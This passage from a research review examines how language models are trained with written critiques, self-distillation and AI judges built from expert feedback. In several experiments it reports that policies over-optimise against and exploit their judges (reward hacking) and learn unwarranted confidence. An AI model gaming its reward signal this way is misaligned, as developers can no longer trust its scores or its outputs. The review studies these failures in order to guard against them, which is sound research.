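| Stories (out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| Other kinds of writing (out of 10) | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

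The content of the critiques mattered. When Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, learning from second attempts worked less well. But Sharma and colleagues' objection to early AI feedback applies here. A critic 30 times the policy's size can put much of the solution into its critique, and Song and colleagues did not compare their methods with fine-tuning on the critic's own answers. AI judges also graded the writing. The last row of the table is the more convincing of the two writing results, because the policy had trained only on stories.

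### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, put the comment before the answer. They collected answers with comments on them, then trained the model to reproduce each answer when its prompt included the comment that the answer had received. The model learned what sort of answer earns what sort of comment. To get a good answer, the user adds a favourable comment, such as "correct and clear", to the prompt. The trained model is a *feedback-conditional policy*, and ideally

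π(y | x, c) ∝ π_old(y | x) × P(c | x, y),

where the last factor is the probability that answer y would receive comment c.

Putting a favourable comment in the prompt therefore raises the odds of a right answer just as selection by a judge does. Both multiply the odds by the rate at which right answers earn praise divided by the rate at which wrong answers do. Unlike selection, the method trains on poor answers too, and it can learn from comments that mix praise and criticism. In a second stage, the policy generates answers with a favourable comment in its prompt, receives new comments on them, and trains on those.

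GPT-5-nano wrote the comments, and all the main tests had known answers. Qwen2.5-7B's average on five mathematics tests rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and 38.7% after the second. GRPO, using scores from GPT-5-nano, reached 38.4%, so the method did about as well as training on scores. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation, Robert and Qader (2026) warn that even random training signals can raise mathematics scores on Qwen models, so the result needs repeating on other models.

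The policy learned what the comments meant. It solved 68.5% of MATH500 problems when its prompt contained praise, and 17.1% when the prompt contained a comment calling the answer incoherent. Casual comments like those of ordinary users worked nearly as well as a professional reviewer's, with scores 2.5 points lower on average.

When the favourable comments included praise for conciseness, the policy wrote shorter answers, received more such praise and shortened its answers further, until training became unstable. Removing comments about length fixed this. Luo and colleagues still relied on scores in part, using correctness to choose the first-stage examples and GPT-5-nano's scores to identify the favourable comments.

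### Rewriting the prompt

A developer can also use written feedback without changing the model's parameters. In prompt rewriting, a language model reads some failed attempts and the feedback on them, then proposes better standing instructions. The developer tests the new instructions and keeps them if they help. The best-known method, GEPA, dates from 2025. The title of the GEPA paper claims that the method "can outperform reinforcement learning".

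Song and colleagues compared their methods with a related one called Feedback Descent, which improves text through repeated comparisons and comments. Feedback Descent raised the story score from 4.2 to 8.3, above GRPO's 6.8, but lowered the score for other kinds of writing from 5.7 to 5.3. Accuracy on the logic puzzles barely changed, going from 5.8% to 5.5%. Better instructions can probably help a model write in a style it already knows, but they are not enough for a model that cannot solve a puzzle.

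### How much of the evidence concerns tasks without a check

Most of these experiments used tasks that a program can check:

| Training method | Source of the feedback | Task | Could a program check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating revisions | The researchers, then hired annotators | Summaries | No |
| SDPO | Error messages and failed tests | Programming | Yes |
| Second attempts and predicted critiques | Qwen3-235B | Puzzles and mathematics | Yes |
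| Second attempts and predicted critiques | Qwen3-235B | Stories and other writing | No |
| Feedback-conditional policy | GPT-5-nano | Mathematics and general reasoning | Yes for mathematics, but not reliably for the free-form answers in general reasoning |

The broadest test on open-ended requests comes from *LLM-as-a-Coach*, which uses 7,500 requests from real users. A *coach* reads the policy's answer, grades it against a rubric, and writes general lessons for similar tasks. After a bland chapter for a guide to Morocco, for example, one lesson was to use specific descriptions instead of repeating superlatives. A copy of the original policy with the lessons in its prompt then serves as the teacher for on-policy distillation. For comparison, GRPO used scores from 1 to 10 that the same model gave with the same rubrics. When the coach was a copy of the policy, the results were:

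| Policy and test | Before training | GRPO | Written lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, new requests | 78.1 | 79.2 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, creative writing | 73.8 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, new requests | 75.7 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B, creative writing | 78.7 | 78.8 | 78.8 |

The gains are small but fairly consistent. GRPO raised scores more on the requests used in training but less on new ones, which suggests that the model had begun to exploit its judge. With GPT-4o as coach, the lead over GRPO on new requests shrank to 0.3 points for Qwen and grew to 1.4 for OLMo. GPT-4o graded all these tests, so any biases it has also affect the results.

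A smaller experiment suggests that the model may not need comments on its own answers. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy scored 64.8 before training, 67.7 after GRPO and 68.6 after training on written lessons. It scored 68.1 when the teacher was given only the rubric, which contains nothing about the model's answer. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a self-teacher with the rubric in its prompt was competitive with GRPO on medical and science questions, and that GRPO did better only with a more expensive judge. A description of what a good answer needs may provide most of the benefit, at least when it suits the request.

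### When the model cannot use the comment, or the comment is wrong

Written feedback helps a model only if the model can act on it. In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues asked models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence. The 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 did this exactly right 38.5% of the time, the version with about 7 billion parameters 8.7%, and smaller ones about 1%. Much smaller models can now use feedback, but SDPO's lead over GRPO still grew with the size of the Qwen3 model, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with an older 1.5-billion-parameter model. This suggests that the strongest models might gain more than any model in these experiments, though Hübotter and colleagues left that question open.

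The same comment can help one model and confuse another. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter critic trained according to how well a particular model revised its work after reading the critique. On creative writing and research reports, this critic was more useful than gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model without that training.

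Critics can also have trouble finding the mistake in an answer. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, gave critics wrong solutions to logic and mathematics problems and a reference solution for each. GPT-5.2 quoted a passage within five sentences of a real error in 57% to 67% of cases. Qwen3-1.7B, reviewing its own work, did so in 18% to 21%. A critic of research plans has no reference solution, so it may well miss more errors.

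Training on a wrong comment can do lasting damage to a model. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow them even when they are incorrect. If a reviewer wrongly objects to a sound control group, the self-teacher lowers the probability of the words that describe the control group. A low score would be equally mistaken, but it would spread the penalty over the whole plan.

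### Learning to act as if it had seen a hint

The self-teacher has information that the policy will lack in use, so training can teach the policy to write as though it had that information. Kim and colleagues found that this can badly damage a model's performance in mathematics. They ran SDPO on about 14,000 problems, with a worked solution as the feedback. SDPO lowered one 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly.

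Kim and colleagues traced the fall to the model expressing less doubt. Without help, the model averaged 13,054 tokens per answer and used words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe" about 180 times. With the full solution in its prompt, it averaged 1,873 tokens and used them nine times, because the problem was already solved. They then fine-tuned the model separately on 800 correct answers of each kind. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 55% to 51% after training on the unaided answers, and to 20% after training on the answers written with the solution in view. The model trained on the second set wrote with the same certainty even without the solution, and it no longer stopped to check its work. Penalising these words during GRPO also lowered performance, but by less.

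Hübotter and colleagues also saw answers get shorter, but in their experiments scores rose. Kim and colleagues suspect that the variety of problems explains the difference. The chemistry questions in the SDPO experiments had only six main types, so a model could do well by confidently following a routine, whereas unfamiliar mathematics problems require it to try ideas and abandon them. If they are right, research plans are probably more like the mathematics problems.

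Robert and Qader describe a related danger, *collapse*, in which the model reasons in fewer and fewer ways. A self-teacher that changes with the policy may speed up collapse, since each becomes more confident by copying the other. Kim and colleagues got better results with a fixed self-teacher, but Hübotter and colleagues did slightly better with one that changed slowly. In *LLM-as-a-Coach*, replacing the teacher with the latest policy after each pass through the data raised the score on new requests from 80.0 to 80.7, but cut accuracy on a separate instruction-following test from 83.1% to 74.9%.

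Giving the self-teacher comments may be safer than giving it solutions. With a reference solution in its prompt, Maniparambil and colleagues' self-teacher reacted little more to the policy's errors than to its sound steps. To react properly, it would have had to find the error while only assigning probabilities, without reasoning in writing. It reacted clearly when given a critique from GPT-5.2 that quoted the faulty sentence and explained the problem. In the logic puzzles, a word such as "Wait" or "Actually" also became its most likely next token at 24% of positions just after an error, compared with 5% with the reference solution. The critique therefore encouraged self-correction, which Kim and colleagues had found that solutions suppressed. These measurements concern the self-teacher's training signal, and the evidence on policies trained this way is still preliminary.

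The form of the feedback also affects training. In *LLM-as-a-Coach*, the small policy's accuracy at following instructions rose from 68.0% to 68.8% when the teacher saw general lessons, but fell to 64.6% when the teacher saw the full critique, apparently because the teacher had begun to write like a critic. *DOPD* (2026) similarly warns that a student may copy outputs that depend on the teacher's extra information without gaining any ability it can use elsewhere.

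For a research plan, the risk depends on whether the policy had the information needed to make the reviewer's comment itself. The policy can learn from a comment that the plan never states which result would count against its hypothesis, because it can state one in every future plan. But if the reviewer writes that another laboratory ran the same experiment last year and found nothing, the policy may learn to reject that experiment without learning the reason, or to dismiss other promising experiments with the same unfounded confidence.

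## Training an AI judge on a small amount of expert feedback

Developers can also use an expert's comments to train the judge instead of the policy. The judge then grades thousands of outputs that the expert never sees, and the policy learns from those grades. A few thousand comments could replace a hundred thousand if the judge picks up the expert's standards. Otherwise, the policy will exploit the differences between the judge's standards and the expert's. Ye and Benton tested this on stories and research plans, with a stronger model standing in for the human expert.

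### The training loop

The policy and the judge began as copies of the same model. One round went as follows:

1. The policy writes a batch of outputs. The expert writes a detailed critique of each one, then scores it from 0 to 100.
2. The judge learns from the expert's gradings, either through instructions in its prompt or by fine-tuning.
3. The policy trains by reinforcement learning on the judge's scores.
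4. Training stops when the expert's scores for new outputs start to fall, or after a fixed number of steps. The expert then grades a fresh batch from the current policy, and the next round begins.

Stopping training in time matters because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse. To catch it when the judge learned through its prompt, they had the expert grade about 100 outputs every 50 steps. Fine-tuned judges stayed reliable for longer, so Ye and Benton updated them on a fixed schedule.

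For the stories, Qwen3-8B wrote stories about 500 suggested topics, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert, instructed to value logical coherence and dislike clichés. For each research plan, Claude Haiku 4.5 read one of about 300 real proposals from two training programmes for alignment researchers, then planned the best first experiment that one researcher could finish in about a week. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the plans on a scale where 50 meant the work of a median alignment researcher.

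The results are shares of the performance gap, whose ceiling is a policy trained directly on the expert's scores:

| Source of the reward | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Judge with a rubric based on expert critiques | 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Judge fine-tuned on expert critiques, smallest version | 80%, with 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
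| Judge fine-tuned on expert critiques, largest version | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The first row is a favorable estimate of the judge's performance, because Ye and Benton used the expert to choose the best point to stop. They also tried rewriting the policy's prompt with GEPA, which brought no improvement for stories and recovered 25% of the gap for plans.

### Teaching the judge through its prompt

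Opus wrote each rubric by reviewing ten outputs, along with its own grades and the weak judge's, and explaining what the weak judge got wrong. For stories, Ye and Benton generated 20 rubrics, tested them on 800 stories that Opus had scored, and averaged the scores from the best three. Almost all the improvement came in the first round. Once the policy had trained against a rubric judge, new rubrics did little to restore the judge's agreement with Opus.

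For plans, the rubrics did no better than the untrained judge. Haiku 4.5 is a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B and could presumably already apply most of the criteria in a rubric.

The rubric method used about 3,000 expert samples on stories, but each rubric drew on only ten. Most of the rest were used to choose between rubrics and check for over-optimisation, so testing the judge took much more expert data than teaching it.

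Ye and Benton also put examples of Opus's gradings in the judge's prompt. Using the same five examples for every story worked worse than a rubric because the policy over-optimised sooner. Giving the judge two graded stories on the same topic as the story being graded recovered about 35% of the gap, using about 5,000 expert samples. The same approach did not help with plans.

### Fine-tuning the judge

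Fine-tuning taught the judge to reproduce Opus's whole grading, from the critique to the final score. This requires a large first batch of graded stories, because fine-tuning on only a small number made Qwen3-8B agree with Opus less than before. The smallest version Ye and Benton used to train a policy began with 3,000 graded stories and added 1,500 after every 500 steps. The largest began with 20,000 and added 10,000 after every 800 steps. A version in between, which began with 9,000, did no better than the smallest, mainly because training became unstable in later rounds. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) say that developers often prefer fine-tuned judges to prompted frontier models because fine-tuned judges are smaller, perform better and resist common biases.

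The fresh batches seem to have been necessary. Ye and Benton used the story judge from each round to train a new policy from scratch. The second- and third-round judges recovered the full gap, but the first-round judge, which was trained only on the untrained policy's stories, did not. The later judges had also trained on more stories in total, which might have helped by itself. But all the judges agreed with Opus about equally on early stories, and the later ones pulled ahead only after several hundred steps, when the policy was writing the kind of story that only they had trained on.

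If 3,000 samples is 50 times fewer than the ceiling needed, the ceiling needed about 150,000 and the smallest fine-tuned judge needed about 7,500. If human experts did the grading at ten minutes a story and $120 an hour, 150,000 gradings would cost $3 million and 7,500 would cost $150,000. The real costs would be higher, because an expert would need more than ten minutes to write a critique as detailed as Opus's. Even so, many research groups could afford the smaller sum.

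The experiment doesn't show whether people could supply feedback of this quality. Opus doesn't get tired, and its preferences are presumably more consistent than those of a group of editors. The experiment also simulates a shortage of expert time, not a policy that has become more capable than its experts. Because Opus both supplied the feedback used to train the judge and scored the final outputs, a policy that had learned to exploit Opus's weaknesses would have looked successful. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, although the differences between methods were mostly larger than those between runs.

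### Does the judge need written comments?

Ye and Benton trained two further kinds of story judge to find out which part of the expert's grading mattered.

One kind of judge learned only from scores and predicted Opus's score for a story without writing anything. It had as much data as the largest fine-tuned judge, starting with 20,000 stories, but the policy still over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round. Each update restored the judge's agreement with Opus on the policy's latest stories, but the agreement soon fell again.

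The other kind learned only from comments. The untrained judge graded each story with Opus's critique in its prompt, but not Opus's score, so it had to choose a score to fit the critique. Ye and Benton threw out any grading that mentioned the critique, then used self-distillation, fine-tuning the judge to write the remaining gradings without seeing the critiques. Starting from 3,000 stories, this judge recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as judges that learned from both comments and scores. It did far better than the score-only judge, which started with more than six times as much data.

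That would suit human experts, who may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a story than to decide whether it deserves a score of 62 or 66.

However, the judges that learned from comments also wrote a critique before scoring, while the score-only judge had no opportunity to reason, so either difference could explain the result. Two earlier results make the comments the more likely cause. Policies hacked judges that reasoned but had learned only from gpt-oss-120b's verdicts, so reasoning alone didn't prevent hacking in that case. Raychev and colleagues' answer-only judges also trained better story writers than their reasoning judges did, so a lack of reasoning isn't always a handicap. A direct test would need a judge that reasons before scoring but learns only from Opus's scores.

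### A judge trained on human ratings of arguments

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment that used ratings from human experts, with far fewer examples and no comments. The ratings come from a dataset that Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues built to test how well models judge reasoning in subjects such as philosophy, decision theory and AI safety (*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, 2025). Each item is a critique of a position. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on qualities such as clarity and correctness, and give it an overall rating.

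One position is an argument meant to derive a moral duty from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains a moral claim. This is mistaken, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Three raters gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique is that the second premise contains the moral claim, because calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral ones. The raters gave this critique between 0.95 and 1.

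The dataset rests on the idea that experts who disagree about a philosophical conclusion can still agree on whether an argument is good. To test this, four to six people independently rated about 50 critiques, then discussed them for seven or eight hours. They resolved nearly all of their large disagreements, most of which came from reading a text differently or expecting different amounts of detail. Some noise remains in the ratings, and Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues estimated in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (August 2026) that even a perfect judge would score only about 85 out of 100 against them. By then the dataset had 1,461 critiques, and one researcher, Emery Cooper, had rated nearly all of them, so a judge trained on it learns largely one person's standards.

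The judge is Qwen 3.6-27B, fine-tuned on 343 of the critiques. An expert takes 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique, so at ten minutes each, the training set would take less than 60 hours to rate. The judge writes no reasoning and instead gives a probability to each digit from 0 to 9. Its rating is the average of the digits, weighted by those probabilities. Training pushes the probabilities towards a bell curve around the expert's rating, so a near miss is penalized only slightly. The bell curve also stops the judge from reaching an average of 5 by splitting its probability between 1 and 9.

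The researchers measured how well the judge ranked critiques of the same position. When the judge ranks two critiques in the wrong order, its error is the difference between their expert ratings. Reversing critiques rated 0.9 and 0.2 gives an error of 0.7, while reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives an error of only 0.02. The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways. The judge's average error on the test critiques fell every time, closing about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8.

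Longer training may close most of the remaining gap. On one of the five divisions, the error was 0.111 before training, 0.076 after three passes through the data and 0.053 after twelve, even though the twelve-pass version trained on only 262 critiques. Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 in a separate small test.

Cooper and colleagues had warned that a judge could do well on this dataset largely by recognising who wrote each critique, because the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. Much of the judge's improvement did come from rejecting poor model-written critiques. Before training, it gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the nearly worthless critiques written by models and 10% of those written by people. After training, it gave none in either group such a high rating. The improvement remained when the researchers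 had the critiques reworded, so the judge had not simply memorised phrases, but it may still rely on features that rewording doesn't change, such as how an argument is laid out.

These results are compatible with Ye and Benton's, whose score-only judge also agreed well with its expert after each update and failed only when a policy was trained against it. The researchers did not train a policy against the conceptual reasoning judge, and they expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. Like the score-only judge, it learned from scores alone and rates without reasoning. A few hundred ratings may be enough to train a judge to assess existing arguments, but a policy trained against that judge may still find it easy to exploit.

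### How many expert labels a judge can save in testing

Developers need expert labels both to train a policy's judge and to check the policy itself. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge can replace surprisingly few of the labels needed to check the policy.

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's answers are correct. Experts mark a small random sample of n answers right or wrong, and a judge marks a much larger number, N. The judge may be biased, so the developer corrects its average using the answers that both have marked:

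estimate = judge's average on the N answers + average of (expert's mark − judge's mark) on the n answers.

This estimate is correct on average, however biased the judge is. But the correction comes from only n answers, so it is noisy unless the judge's marks closely follow the expert's. If ρ is the correlation between the two sets of marks, no unbiased method of combining them can make each expert label count for more than

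1/(1 − ρ²)

labels. Dorner and colleagues then prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly. With such a judge, each expert label counts for at most two. A thousand expert labels and a million judge marks tell the developer no more than 2,000 expert labels would.

For example, suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 answers right, and a judge marks 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong answers correctly. The judge rejects 9 of the 10 wrong answers but also 9 of the 90 right ones, so half of its rejections are mistaken. Here ρ² is 0.39, and each expert label counts for 1.6. If the same judge marks a model that is right only half the time, ρ² is 0.64 and each expert label counts for 2.8, because there are many more errors to find.

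In tests on multiple-choice questions and on experts' comparisons of chatbot answers, the benefit was usually below two, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the model it judged. The main exception was when leading models judged a much weaker one.

The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering, or when a developer can train a specialised judge more accurate than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit for the standard correction method is a factor of four. Choosing the sample more cleverly than at random can also help, though in Dorner and colleagues' experiments the gain rarely exceeded a factor of two.

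The theorem also concerns measuring a model, not training one, and even a badly biased judge can improve a policy. Ye and Benton's 20-fold saving therefore doesn't conflict with the two-fold limit. The limit is relevant to the checks they made during training, each of which used 100 expert gradings. If something similar holds for scores from 0 to 100, a judge no better than the policy could have reduced that number to 50 at best.

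### Choosing what the experts see

Ye and Benton tested whether scarce expert time is better spent on selected outputs than on random ones. When building prompts for the story judge, they compared random choice with picking stories that the judge scored inconsistently on repeated gradings, and with picking stories on which the judge and Opus disagreed most. The last method is possible only after Opus has graded the whole pool. Neither alternative made the judge agree with Opus more closely than random choice did. Two prompts built from the same stories differed more in agreement with Opus than the selection methods did on average. But a prompt can hold only five or ten graded examples, and Ye and Benton did not test selection for fine-tuning, where thousands of stories could make the choice matter more.

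Selection did little in a larger comparison too. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters by DPO on AI judges' preferences between the policies' own answers. Favouring prompts on which the policy was most uncertain brought no consistent gain over random choice, and each round of selecting, labelling and training took about 20 times as long. Selection did help one fragile 2-billion-parameter model. That model's score on general benchmarks fell by about 10 points on average with random pairs, because some runs collapsed, but barely changed with selected pairs.

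Sending people the labels that an AI probably got wrong looks more promising. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) have an AI choose between the two answers in every pair, then train a reward model on those choices. The reward model learns the patterns that most of the choices share. They keep a label if the reward model strongly favours the same answer, reverse it automatically if the model strongly favours the other, and have people judge the doubtful pairs in between. Then they train a new reward model and repeat the process. On two standard datasets, this matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work. Because the comparison is with labelling everything, it doesn't show how much of the saving came from choosing the right pairs.

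This kind of selection may work better because Xu and colleagues also train on the pairs that people never see, so a human label is valuable wherever it corrects an error. Oh and colleagues train only on the pairs they select, so each selected pair has to improve the policy more than a random one would. Suppose an AI has labelled 1,000 pairs and got 200 wrong. A person who checks 100 random pairs will correct about 20 mistakes. If the reward model can find 100 pairs of which 60 are wrong, checking those pairs instead will correct 60.

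The method is weakest against consistent errors. If the AI always prefers the longer answer, the reward model will learn to prefer it too and will confidently agree with every resulting mistake, so those pairs aren't sent to a person for review. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a sample of the confident labels. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than ten pairs in a dataset of 10,000. If the AI were wrong on one confident label in 20, checking ten would miss the problem about 60% of the time.
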